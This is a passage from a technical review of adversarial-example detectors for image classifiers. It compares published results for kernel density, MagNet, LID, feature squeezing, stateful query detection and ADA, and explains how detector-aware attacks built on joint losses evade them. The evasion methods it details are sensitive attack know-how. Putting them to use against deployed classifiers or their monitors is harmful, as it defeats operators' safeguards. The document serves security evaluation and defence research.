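The kernel density score doesn't depend on unused pixels. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, compute it from the output h(x) of the classifier's last hidden layer, and their detector flags an image if the score is too low. The score is the average of exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ) over the training images s in the predicted class. Carlini and Wagner's paper omits the minus sign, which would give the highest scores to the images furthest from the training data. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the detector caught C&W images in their MNIST tests, and without the minus sign it should have failed there too.

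It did fail on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the C&W images had a higher density than their originals. A detector that flags low densities is unlikely to catch images whose densities have mostly risen, although the 80% is not a detection rate, because a detector does not have the original for comparison.

Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, density fell for 92.4% of C&W images. They used the L0 version of the attack, which changes few pixels but can change each one a lot, while Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version. Feinman and colleagues' changes had an average L2 size of 2.70, whereas Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 0.169 to fool one undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The two groups also used different classifiers, so the choice of norm may not fully explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the low density Feinman and colleagues observed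 was not a general property of adversarial examples, or even of C&W attacks.

#### MagNet and the L1 norm

MagNet's designers tested it against C&W attacks in L2 at several confidence levels. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tried an attack called EAD, which adds an L1 penalty to the C&W objective:

c · ℓ(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁

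At each step, EAD restores any pixel that would differ from the original by β or less, and moves every other pixel back towards its original value by β. This removes many small changes and leaves larger ones on the pixels that matter most to the classifier. Setting β to zero gives the ordinary C&W attack.

Lu and colleagues made their adversarial images using an undefended classifier, then tested them on the same classifier protected by MagNet. They counted an attack as successful if MagNet didn't flag the image and the classifier still mislabelled MagNet's reconstruction of it. At the best settings they found, C&W succeeded on 10% of MNIST images and 52% of CIFAR-10 images, while EAD succeeded on about 90% and 80%, respectively.

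The successful EAD images were also further from the originals in L2, at an average distance of 2.80 on MNIST compared with 1.48 for C&W. But how the attack distributes the change must matter as well as its size. Lu and colleagues also raised C&W's confidence on MNIST as far as κ = 40, which makes its changes larger, and MagNet still stopped about 90% or more of the attacks at every level.

A larger change to an image does not always help the attacker. MagNet was weakest against C&W at confidence levels between 10 and 20, because its autoencoder could often repair images attacked at lower confidence and its detector usually caught those attacked at higher confidence.

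Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce its published performance, so the original might have stopped more of these attacks. The gap between C&W and EAD is harder to explain this way, because they tested both attacks against the same copy.

### The smallest change and a fixed confidence

Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, because researchers usually want the smallest change to the input that works. An attacker may not care how small the change is. Feinman and colleagues tested two versions of BIM, one that stopped when the classifier first made a mistake and one that continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. They measured how each version affected density and Bayesian uncertainty, the score based on randomly switching off units in the classifier.

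| CIFAR-10 images attacked with BIM | Uncertainty rose | Density fell |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the first mistake | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| Continuing well past it | 4.0% | 98.8% |

An uncertainty detector designed around the first kind of attack would miss almost all of the second, as happened in Ma and colleagues' tests. Density worked better on the second kind, so Feinman and colleagues combined the uncertainty and density scores, but they used attack images to fit the combination.

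#### LID at other confidence levels

The LID detector's designers tested it against the C&W attack only at κ = 0, the attack's lowest confidence setting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that LID cannot detect high-confidence adversarial examples, even when the attacker does not know the detector exists. The result left open whether training the detector on high-confidence examples would solve the problem.

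Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried this. For each attack, they trained one LID detector at every confidence level and tested it at the same level. They then trained another on a mixture of all five levels. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| κ | C&W, trained at the same κ | C&W, trained on the mixture | EAD, trained at the same κ | EAD, trained on the mixture |
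|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 93.9 | 83.2 | 92.3 | 82.9 |
| 20 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 83.7 |
| 30 | 82.9 | 82.0 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| 40 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 83.4 |

LID's result is near-perfect for C&W at κ = 0 but for little else in the table. At that setting, the detector caught 89% of C&W images but only 43% of EAD images. At κ = 40, it caught about 40% of each. Lu, Chen and Yu give no false-positive rates for these figures, so the AUCs are safer to compare.

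They conclude that training on mixed confidence levels ruins the detector's performance. On CIFAR-10, this is true mainly at low confidence, and the mixture makes almost no difference from κ = 30 upwards.

LID learns its layer weights from attack images, so in these tests it had information that a detector fitted only to clean images would lack. In most of the tests it had trained on the same attack at the same confidence, and it still did poorly on several. *ML-LOO* (2019), which proposes a rival detector, similarly reports that LID, the Mahalanobis detector and a detector combining density and uncertainty all fail on attacks of mixed confidence.

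Lu, Chen and Yu also tested transferred attacks, which are made on a different network from the one the detector protects. On MNIST at κ = 40, 98% of the transferred EAD images fooled the classifier, and LID flagged only 31% of all the transferred EAD images. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, LID flagged just 1% of the transferred C&W images, but the classifier labeled 96% of those images correctly, so there were few successful attacks to catch.

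### Feature squeezing and larger changes

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, introduced the feature-squeezing detector, which uses several simplified copies of each image. One copy has fewer colour levels, and another has each pixel replaced by the median of a small neighbourhood. The score is the largest change in the classifier's output:

score(x) = max over the copies x̂ of ‖g(x) − g(x̂)‖₁

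where g(x) is the list of class probabilities. The idea is that simplifying an image should remove an attacker's small changes but leave the picture recognisable.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. They chose the simplifications by testing several combinations on eleven attacks, so the design depends partly on those attacks. The detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, with a false-positive rate of 4.0%, and 85% on CIFAR-10, with a rate of 4.9%.

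On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of FGSM images and 55% of BIM images, although these are older and simpler attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that the detector missed many of these images because FGSM and BIM make larger changes. Their measurements don't support this for BIM. BIM images were closer to the originals in both L2 and L∞ than images from the L∞ version of C&W, yet the detector caught at least 98% of those C&W images, so the size of the changes alone can't explain the difference.

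Size does matter within a single attack, however. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used Xu and colleagues' classifiers and thresholds. They ran standard attacks at higher strengths, without adapting them to the detector. The table shows how often C&W fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier and evaded the detector, in tests on 100 images:

| κ | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label (the next class) | Average largest pixel change, any wrong label |
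|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 8/255 |
| 30 | 78% | 51% | 19/255 |
| 50 | 96% | 98% | 33/255 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 62/255 |

Xu and colleagues used κ = 10 and required the attacker to reach a chosen wrong label. When Sharma and Chen accepted any wrong label, about a third of the attacks evaded detection with no increase in confidence. The original tests therefore also relied on an assumption about the attacker's goal. An iterative form of FGSM evaded detection every time. Its largest change to a pixel value averaged 18/255, slightly above the 16/255 that Mizrahi and colleagues allow in their tests.

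The MNIST results are more favourable to the detector. Iterative FGSM also reached 100% success when it could aim for any wrong label, but the largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sharma and Chen acknowledge that these images are clearly distorted. Their high-confidence EAD images also got past the detector, and they consider these much less visibly distorted.

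Xu and colleagues argue that attacks with no limit on the change to an image are not a useful test, because an attacker with enough freedom can force any label by making the image unrecognisable. They were replying to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017), whose attack targeted feature squeezing directly. Xu and colleagues ran that attack on their MNIST detector, and it succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success. When they clipped the changes so that no pixel moved by more than 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%.

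Some limit on the attacker is necessary, but clipping images to fit the limit after the attack is a weak way to test it. The attack searched for images without that limit, so clipping probably spoils many of the ones it found. An attack that searched within the limit from the start might find others that work.

The detector may still be strong within that limit on MNIST. One of its simplifications turns every pixel black or white, with a cutoff of 0.5. A change of 0.3 can't push a pixel across the cutoff if it started below 0.2 or above 0.8, as most MNIST pixels do. The simplified copy would look almost the same as before the attack, and the classifier would probably give it the correct label. But if the attacker can change pixels by more than 0.5, any pixel can cross the cutoff.

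Xu and colleagues chose 0.3 because many other papers treat it as reasonable. By coincidence, it is also a limit that suits this detector.

### Recognisable queries

An attacker without access to a classifier's internals can still send it images and observe how its outputs change. Two common attacks of this kind, HopSkipJump and the Boundary attack, usually need more than 20,000 queries to produce one adversarial example. Some detectors look for signs of such an attack in the sequence of queries instead of examining each image separately.

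Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, published a detector of this kind in June 2026. It works in two phases:

1. The detector rounds each query's pixel values coarsely, with some secret randomness, and compares small pieces of the result with pieces of earlier queries. If enough pieces match, it groups the queries together.
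2. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector follows the probability of the class it predicted for the first one. If a statistical test (the Ljung–Box test) finds that successive values are correlated, it flags the group.

The second phase is there because harmless queries, such as frames from a security camera, can also be similar. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities should follow a trend.

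Lee, Fang and Chang tuned both phases on queries from one attack, the Square attack, and then tested the detector on that attack and four others. It caught an average of 100% of the attack queries on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. False positives averaged 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. Each test hid 50 attack queries among about 7,000 harmless ones. If the 6% is a share of the harmless queries, as a false-positive rate normally is, the ImageNet detector would flag about 420 harmless queries along with the 50 attack queries.

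The detector generalizes well to other searches, but its threat model assumes that the attacker runs one. An attacker can instead make an adversarial example on a substitute network and submit it once. The second phase needs 15 queries, so it would never begin. Lee, Fang and Chang exclude this attack because a substitute needs suitable training data and can be expensive to build. Those obstacles hinder some attackers, but the detector doesn't create them, and Lu, Chen and Yu's MNIST results show how well transferred images can work.

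#### Does evasion need too much noise?

Attackers can also try to make their queries look less alike. The OARS method first probes the detector to learn how much random noise will get a query past it, then adds that much noise to the queries of an ordinary attack. Lee, Fang and Chang argue that their detector forces OARS to add so much noise that the noise undermines the attack.

This argument confuses changes to the final adversarial example with changes to the queries the attacker sends while searching for it. The threat model requires only that the final example be within some distance ε of the original. It doesn't limit the queries, which nobody may ever look at. Noise in the queries makes the classifier's answers less informative, so the search may take longer or fail, but the final image doesn't have to contain that noise.

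The noise is also not obviously excessive. To evade the first phase on ImageNet, OARS with HopSkipJump added random values of up to 17.9 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is close to the budget of 16/255 that some detection papers allow in the adversarial example itself. Lee, Fang and Chang give no numerical value for ε, so this noise does not exceed any limit they state.

The experiments are better evidence that the detector is hard to evade. Lee, Fang and Chang ran OARS with HopSkipJump and with the Boundary attack against the detector's first phase alone, on 20 images from each data set. Neither attack produced an adversarial example within 50,000 queries. On ImageNet, the same attacks succeeded 35% and 55% of the time against Blacklight, an earlier detector that also looks for similar queries.

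This is encouraging, but the sample is small. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail on all 20 images about one time in twenty. On CIFAR-10, the attacks also failed every time against Blacklight, so that comparison doesn't show an improvement. Both attacks tried to evade detection in the same way, by adding random noise to each query.

The paper's discussion describes OARS as succeeding with a lot of noise, but its results show no successes. If the results are correct, two attacks ran out of queries. That would make the detector useful against similar attacks with similar resources, but it wouldn't show that every successful evasion must produce a noisy image.

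### Limits that an application enforces

The system itself enforces some limits on attackers by rejecting or changing any input that breaks them. An application that accepts only ordinary image files forces every colour value to be a whole number from 0 to 255, and Xu and colleagues rounded their attacked images to match. An operator could also blank the border of every digit image before classifying it. Attackers would then gain nothing by altering the border, but the PCA detector would lose the clue it relies on.

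An operator can also limit the number of queries, which would make Lee, Fang and Chang's 50,000-query limit a real restriction. The operator would have to apply the limit across accounts, since their threat model allows an attacker to use several. It would not stop an image that someone made elsewhere and sent once.

Limits on the attacker's own computing differ from limits the operator can enforce. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence is no more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. They also say threat models should not contain unrealistic constraints. Secrecy about the detector may be one such constraint.

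Whether the attacker must limit visible changes depends on the application. A badly distorted image will probably fail if a person checks each image and can reject it, but visible changes don't matter if no person sees the images. The attacker's purpose may also impose a limit. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter needs viewers to recognise it but may not mind if it looks altered. A small L∞ budget doesn't exactly match either limit, because an image can change a great deal in L∞ and still be easy to recognise.

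Researchers often adopt a perturbation budget, a limit on how much an attacker can change an input, for convenience. It also makes experiments repeatable and lets people compare detectors under the same conditions. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend specific, testable claims, such as 90% accuracy within an L∞ distance of 0.031 against an attacker with full access. For a detector, a similar claim would also give the false-positive rate. An operator could then ask whether anything in the application keeps attackers within that distance.

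Assuming that the attacker is limited to a particular algorithm, a fixed κ or a single norm is harder to justify, because an operator can't enforce any of these limits. A detection rate for C&W at κ = 0 is a useful measurement of that attack, but it doesn't show what will happen when an attacker sets κ to 40.

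## Must a detector withstand an attacker who knows it is there?

Some designers assume that attackers don't know about the detector. An operator can try to ensure this by keeping the detector secret, but researchers disagree about whether an evaluation should rely on this assumption.

Carlini and Wagner say it should not. After evading all ten of the detectors they tested, they wrote that designers must also show that an attacker who is aware of a defence can't evade it. Miller and colleagues call this the "strong white box requirement" and give four main objections:

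- Only an insider could give an attacker full knowledge of a secret detector, and organisations have other ways to guard against insiders.
- An attacker can study a classifier by sending it inputs and looking at the labels, but there may be no similar way to study a detector.
- A defender can install several defences and pick one at random for each input, so even an insider can't predict which one an image will face.
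- The requirement doesn't mention false positives, although any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more clean inputs.

They add that the requirement may be impossible to meet, because the attacker knows everything, including the detector's threshold, while the defender knows nothing about the attacker. They would rather test a detector against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the detector, which they consider fairer and more realistic.

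The objection about false positives applies to Carlini and Wagner's sentence but not to the list of recommendations it comes from. In the next item on that list, they recommend that designers report both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, including at least the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even if no detector can stop every informed attack, a designer can still measure how many get through.

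The argument about insiders is stronger for a detector that one organisation builds and runs privately. But when discussing backdoors, Miller and colleagues themselves mention that a classifier may be part of a phone app with many users. If the detector is in the app too, every user has a copy. An attacker may also recognise a published detector, or guess which one a company would choose.

### How ADA works

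Miller and colleagues tested their own detector, ADA, against both kinds of attacker. If a picture of a bird has been altered so that the classifier calls it an automobile, its features should be unusual for an automobile. ADA checks for this, as I-defender does, and also checks whether the features are too typical of some other class, in this case birds.

ADA starts with a model of how the features z at some layer are distributed for clean images of each class, f(z | class). For a new image, let d be the class the classifier assigns. As Miller and colleagues describe the basic version, the detector guesses the original class, s, by finding the class other than d for which f(z | class) is highest. It then compares two opinions about whether the image belongs to d or s. One comes from the feature model:

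P_d = f(z | d) / ( f(z | d) + f(z | s) ), P_s = 1 − P_d

The other, Q_d and Q_s, comes from the classifier's own probabilities for d and s, rescaled to add up to 1. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

score = P_d · log(P_d / Q_d) + P_s · log(P_s / Q_s)

The score is zero if the classifier and the feature model assign the same probabilities, and the detector flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose the classifier gives "automobile" 95% and "bird" 5%. If the feature model gives them 90% and 10%, the score is about 0.02. If the feature model gives them 20% and 80%, the score is about 1.9.

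The best-performing version, which Miller and colleagues describe in the paper that introduced ADA, computes such scores for pairs of features and for every possible original class. It gives more weight to pairs of classes that the classifier rarely confuses, because confusion between them is less likely to be an ordinary mistake. It then uses the layer with the highest total.

All versions assume that the attacker makes only a small change. If the altered picture still looks like a bird, its features should still resemble a bird's, not those of a typical automobile. A larger change might make them resemble an automobile's, and the two classifications would then agree on "automobile".

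In *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2021), two of whom designed ADA, found signs of this in features near the classifier's output. Attacked images of cats that the classifier called dogs lay close to images of real dogs there. The researchers also acknowledge that the tests of ADA did not cover larger, high-confidence changes.

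The score also doesn't measure how strange an image is overall. If an attack makes the features a thousand times less probable under both classes, P_d and P_s stay the same. The score therefore changes only if the classifier's probabilities do.

### Effective success on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, ADA caught 81% of C&W images at a false-positive rate of 12%, and 96% at 28%. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the supervised detector of Metzen and colleagues caught 81% at a false-positive rate of 28%. ADA did clearly better, but a false-positive rate of 12% is still high.

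Miller and colleagues also measure effective success, the share of attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and escape detection:

effective success = share that fool the classifier × share of those that go undetected

A very weak attack has low effective success because it usually fails to fool the classifier. At the weakest C&W setting tested, only 31% of attempts fooled it. Stronger attacks fool the classifier more often, but ADA also detects them more easily. When the attacker doesn't know about ADA, effective success therefore rises with attack strength to a peak of about 13%, then falls.

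The formula for the score suggests one reason for the fall. In the bird example, if a stronger attack raises the classifier's confidence in "automobile" from 95% to 99.9% while the feature model still gives it 20%, the score rises from about 1.9 to 5.0. Miller and colleagues instead attribute the fall to heavily altered images becoming outliers for every class. That would make many detectors more likely to flag such images, but ADA's score doesn't change when the probability drops equally for both classes.

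They conclude that an attacker facing a good detector needs to keep changes small. But a larger budget can't hurt an attacker who can use only part of it. If success peaks at an L2 distance of 3, someone with a budget of 5 can stop at 3. An attacker could also choose a different strength for each image, which might succeed more often than any single strength. The drop in success beyond the peak matters mainly for attackers unaware of the detector, who can't know where the peak is and may go past it.

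#### The informed attack

For an attacker who knows both the classifier and ADA, effective success peaked at about 25%, at an L2 distance of about 2.9 and a false-positive rate of 14%. ADA's designers call this only modestly higher than for an unaware attacker, comparing it with the 19% of C&W images that ADA missed at a false-positive rate of 12%. Nearly all of those images fooled the classifier, so the unaware attacker's effective success was also close to 19%. The designers' later review reports a lower peak of 13% for the unaware attacker, probably because its threshold flags more clean images. The gap between 13% and 25% may therefore overstate how much knowing about the detector helped this attack.

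ADA's designers also created the informed attack, which seems to have been weak. It went through the image pixel by pixel, changed one colour value at a time by 0.05, and kept each change that improved a combined objective for fooling the classifier and the detector. At a distance of 2.5, fewer than 40% of attempts fooled even the classifier, although that distance is about fifteen times the average Carlini and Wagner needed against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifiers differed, but an attack that often fails with such a large change is a poor test of the detector.

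Over 40% of the images that fooled the classifier at that distance also escaped ADA. The later review puts this share at only about 25% at the peak, on the grounds that nearly all attempts there fooled the classifier. That would require the share of attempts that fooled the classifier to rise from below 40% at a distance of 2.5 to nearly 100% at 2.9. If it didn't, ADA detected a smaller share of the images that fooled the classifier than the review suggests.

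An informed attacker's chance of being caught can also be lower than the 75% that a peak of 25% suggests, because someone with a copy of the classifier and the detector can check each image before sending it. Miller and colleagues point out that attackers may start from images of their own. Such an attacker could alter about four images and send only the one that works. The 25% is more reassuring if the attacker has to alter one particular image.

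The designers also stress the attacker's workload. Making an ordinary C&W image took 0.72 seconds, over 600 times as long as checking one with ADA, and the informed attack takes longer. The extra time doesn't matter to an attacker who needs only one image, though it could matter to one who needs millions.

The main evidence on how well ADA withstands informed attackers is a single attack by its designers. No one else seems to have published an attack on it. Raghuram and colleagues designed an informed attack, but aimed it at detectors that use nearest neighbours, as their own does. They also argue that detectors like ADA, which model the probability density of a layer's features, are poorly suited to layers with very many dimensions. ADA's use of feature pairs partly addresses this.

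### Does secrecy protect the detector?

Carlini and Wagner showed for several detectors that attacks transfer well from an attacker's substitute detector to the real one. Miller and colleagues later wrote that "no one has shown" this, although the paper they were answering reports it for some of those detectors.

These were limited-knowledge tests, in which the attacker makes images that evade a substitute detector and tries them on the real one. One detector, by Grosse and colleagues, is a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Another computes the uncertainty score of Feinman and colleagues by randomly switching off units, a technique called dropout.

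| Detector (all on MNIST) | What the attacker used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | A separate 5% of the training data | As successful as with full knowledge, with equally large changes |
| Metzen and colleagues' subnetwork | A detector trained on the other half of the data | 84% of attacks transferred, or 98% with changes 28% larger |
| Grosse and colleagues' extra class | A model trained on the other half of the data | 98% succeeded, the same as with no defence |
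| Dropout uncertainty | A model trained on different data | 90% transferred, or 98% with changes 15% larger |

The kernel density result is the most relevant to unsupervised detectors, because the score is an average over clean training images. Even with full knowledge of the detector, Carlini and Wagner approximated the score using only 100 random training images. A different sample of clean images gives much the same average, so keeping the exact images secret provides little protection.

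The detector made the attack harder, raising the average L2 change from 2.05 without a defence to 3.81, at which point people could begin to notice it. The average was the same whether or not the attacker had the defender's data.

The Metzen and Grosse detectors are supervised, so their results are weaker evidence about detectors fitted only to clean images. They still show that two networks trained on different data can fail on the same inputs. In Zheng and Hong's test of I-defender, however, the AUC stayed at about 83 when they built the attack on a separately trained copy. They used only one copy, and an attacker can train several and look for images that evade them all.

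#### MagNet and random choice

MagNet's designers claimed it protects against an attacker who knows it is in use but doesn't know its parameters. They had the defender train several autoencoders and choose one at random to reconstruct each image. This is close to what Miller and colleagues suggest. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested it in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*.

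They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, none of them among the defender's 16. They then searched for images that fooled the classifier after reconstruction by any of the 32 and that none of their 32 detectors would flag. To leave a margin for error, they set their own detectors to flag 1% of clean images, whereas the defender's flagged 0.1%. They attacked 1,000 test images from each data set, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target:

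| Data set | Success against MagNet | Average L2 change, no defence | Average L2 change, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

By contrast, *MagNet* reports 99.5% accuracy on MNIST images altered by the ordinary L2 version of C&W. A defender who could tolerate more than 0.1% false positives might have stopped some of the new attacks, but the result shows that neither secret parameters nor a random choice among similar autoencoders was enough.

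The dropout detector relies on randomness, and Carlini and Wagner evaded it 98% of the time by searching for images that worked under many random settings at once. On CIFAR-10, the change needed to evade the detector became about five times as large, though it was still imperceptible. They call randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

Miller and colleagues propose choosing among several distinct defences, which should be harder to evade than near-identical copies. An attacker who can evade only one of three equally likely detectors still gets through about a third of the time. Running all three on every image would stop those attacks but produce more false positives.

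### Learning from the system's answers

An attacker who can't build a good substitute from public information may be able to learn from the system's responses. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences this way. Their adaptive attacker

1. obtains some or all of the defender's training images;
2. sends them to the defended system and records the labels it returns;
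3. trains a substitute on those labels instead of the original ones; and
4. attacks the substitute and submits the resulting images to the real system.

Training the substitute on the system's own labels should make it imitate the defended classifier more closely. The researchers gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the training data. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence. Only two of the nine, Odds and a method called BUZz, include detection, so this result is weak evidence about detectors.

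Mahmood and colleagues also explain why these tests are needed even if an attack with full knowledge fails. Such attacks usually follow gradients, and some defences make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. An attack through a substitute model avoids this problem. Carlini and Wagner reasoned that if a full-knowledge attack fails, one with less knowledge must fail too. This is true of the best possible attacks, because an attacker who knows everything can also train a substitute, but not of every attack that researchers run.

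Miller and colleagues object that the attacker may never see the detector's decisions. They advise against answering "don't know" when the detector flags an input, because that would let the attacker query the detector. The system would then have to return an ordinary label and raise the alarm silently. That could work if staff review flagged inputs later. But it rules out some responses that Miller and colleagues recommend elsewhere, such as blocking the attacker's access or having a self-driving car pull over, since an attacker could notice these and learn that the image had been flagged.

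They also tried to detect the querying itself. One attack trains a substitute for a classifier by sending the classifier altered images. On CIFAR-10, a version of ADA that examines queries in batches detected this attack with an AUC above 0.97 in the attack's later stages, before the substitute was accurate enough to be very useful. The method is less likely to work against Mahmood and colleagues' attacker, who can send genuine training images. Those images are clean, so the detector should flag them no more often than other clean inputs.

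### Claims limited to unaware attackers

A designer can reasonably test a detector only against attackers who don't know it is there, and say so. ADA's results support the claim that it catches 81% of L2 C&W images on CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 12%, when the attacker ignores it. That result is useful to an operator who expects people to run standard attack tools without studying the system, especially if the operator's detector is private and not the only safeguard.

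The claim also has to name the attacks the detector was tested against, because even an attacker who doesn't know about the detector can get past it with an attack that wasn't tested. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* showed this for MagNet using the EAD attack.

Carlini and Wagner recommend testing whether secret parameters protect a detector by training a copy of the defence and attacking the copy. They argue that attacks on an undefended classifier underestimate what an attacker who knows about the defence but not its parameters can do. Wang and colleagues mainly assume an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, but they also test their detector against one with full knowledge.

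Detection rates against attackers who don't know about a detector can't show how much protection will remain if they find out. MagNet stopped 99.5% of ordinary C&W attacks on MNIST but about 1% of attacks by someone who had trained copies of it. On CIFAR-10, ADA stopped 81% of attacks by unaware attackers and about 75% by aware ones, but the 75% comes from its designers' own attack, and a stronger one could lower it.

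## How does an adaptive attack fool the classifier and the detector at once?

An attacker who knows about a detector needs an image that

1. stays within the perturbation budget ε;
2. gets a wrong label from the classifier, often one particular label t; and
3. gets a score below the detector's threshold.

The first condition is easy to enforce, because PGD moves the image back inside the budget after every step. If there is no detector, the attacker only has to follow the classifier's gradient. With a detector, a step that makes the classifier favor the wrong label may also make the image more suspicious to the detector, so the attacker has two goals that can conflict.

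### One loss for two goals

The usual method is to add the two goals together and run PGD on the sum:

J(x′) = L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)

Here L is the classifier's loss for the target label, which is low when the classifier gives the image that label. g is the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious images, and λ is the weight given to g.

A value of λ that works at one point in the search may fail at another. Suppose an image has only two pixels, the gradient of the classifier loss is (3, 1), and the gradient of the detector score is (−2, 2). A gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so the attacker steps the opposite way. The joint loss has the gradient (3 − 2λ, 1 + 2λ), and a small step against it lowers both terms only if λ is between 0.5 and 2.5. With a smaller λ, the step raises the detector score, and with a larger one it raises the classifier loss. If the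 detector's gradient later shrinks to (−0.2, 0.2) and the classifier's stays the same, λ must be between 5 and 25, so no fixed value works for both steps.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that the attacker doesn't know in advance which values of λ would lead to a successful image. Neural networks also have irregular loss surfaces, so λ has to suit the start of the search as well as the end. In the worst case, the attacker would have to keep changing λ while working on a single image.

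Designers who test their own detectors with a joint loss choose λ in different ways. *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detector's unweighted statistic from a classifier loss that the attacker maximises, which amounts to λ = 1. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gives each of its detector's two scores its own weight, then tries a range of values for the detector's overall weight. Trying a range is a safer test because an attacker can keep whichever value works for each image.

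*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fixed the weight at 0.1. It studies models that match images with captions. One of its scores is the average distance from an image's features to those of its ten nearest clean neighbours. Adding this score to the attacker's loss lowered the score's AUC from 96–100 to 51–74 against attacks on the image features, alone or together with the text. An AUC of 51 is barely better than guessing, though the paper describes the detector as robust.

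Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' results for another score, LID, suggest that the fixed weight sometimes hurt the attacker. In all four tests of an attack on the combined image and text features, the AUC rose when the attack took the detector into account, in one case from 74 to 90, so the attacker would have done better to ignore the detector. The adaptive tests also used smaller batches, so the weight may not be the only cause.

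### Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density

The kernel density detector flags an image if its features are too far from those of the training images in its predicted class. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density to their usual objective:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ_KDE(x′)), with ℓ_KDE(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − m, 0)

Here ℓ is the C&W loss for the target label, and m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The penalty shrinks as the density rises, then stays at zero once the image has a higher density than half of the training images. The logarithm probably helps because KDE is an average of exponentials and can vary by many orders of magnitude.

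They ran the attack in two phases:

1. They used the ordinary C&W attack to find an image with the target label. The detector would typically flag this image.
2. They started from that image and minimised the full objective, including the penalty, by gradient descent.

Because the attack was split into two phases, it could use one value of c to change the label and another to hide the change. A single-phase attack would have had to use the same value for both.

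Like the ordinary C&W attack, this one has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so the detector's benefit is measured by the increase in the average change. On MNIST, the mean L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.14 instead of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Carlini and Wagner aimed for a density above that of half the training images, but a detector that flags only 5% of clean images accepts many images with much lower densities. An attacker who aimed just above the detector's threshold could probably fool both models with a smaller change to the image.

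### A correct loss that barely worked

For some detectors, Carlini and Wagner folded the two goals into a single model. They kept the classifier's N logits and added one more, for an extra class called "adversarial":

Z_{N+1}(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max over i of Zᵢ(x)

where D(x) is positive if the detector flags the image. As long as the highest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector raises an alarm. An ordinary C&W attack on this combined model therefore has to satisfy both conditions to reach its target label. It evaded a supervised detector by Gong and colleagues on every MNIST image, with changes only about 13% larger than those needed without a defence.

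They then tried the same construction on the dropout detector, replacing D(x) with U(x) − τ, where U is the detector's uncertainty score (how much the classifier's outputs vary when random units are turned off) and τ is the threshold. This is correct in principle, since the extra class still has the largest output exactly when U exceeds τ. But the detector caught 60% of the resulting images, compared with 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 for attacks that didn't take the detector into account.

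The loss was badly scaled because U depends on the classifier's probabilities instead of its logits, and probabilities change very unevenly as the logits change. If the target's logit is 10 ahead of its only rival, the rival's probability is about 0.00005. If the lead doubles to 20, that probability falls by a factor of about 22,000. The loss is therefore steep in some places and almost flat in others, so no single constant c can balance it against the distance term.

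Carlini and Wagner's repair leaves U out of the loss. They sampled K copies of the classifier, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and added up the C&W losses of all the copies:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

If every copy gives the image the target label, other random settings probably will too, and the outputs will vary little. All the terms use logits, which avoids the scaling problem. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean L2 distance of 3.68 on MNIST. (Matching the logits of a clean image from another class is another way to evade a detector without putting its score in the loss.)

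The attacker had the same knowledge and goal in both attempts. A tester who stopped after the first would have concluded that the detector blocks most informed attacks, when the first attempt actually failed because of its loss function.

### Wasted perturbation

Even a well-scaled joint loss can favour an image that fails. Suppose that each term must be below zero for the attack to succeed, and that λ = 1:

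| | Classifier term | Detector term | Joint loss | Does the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
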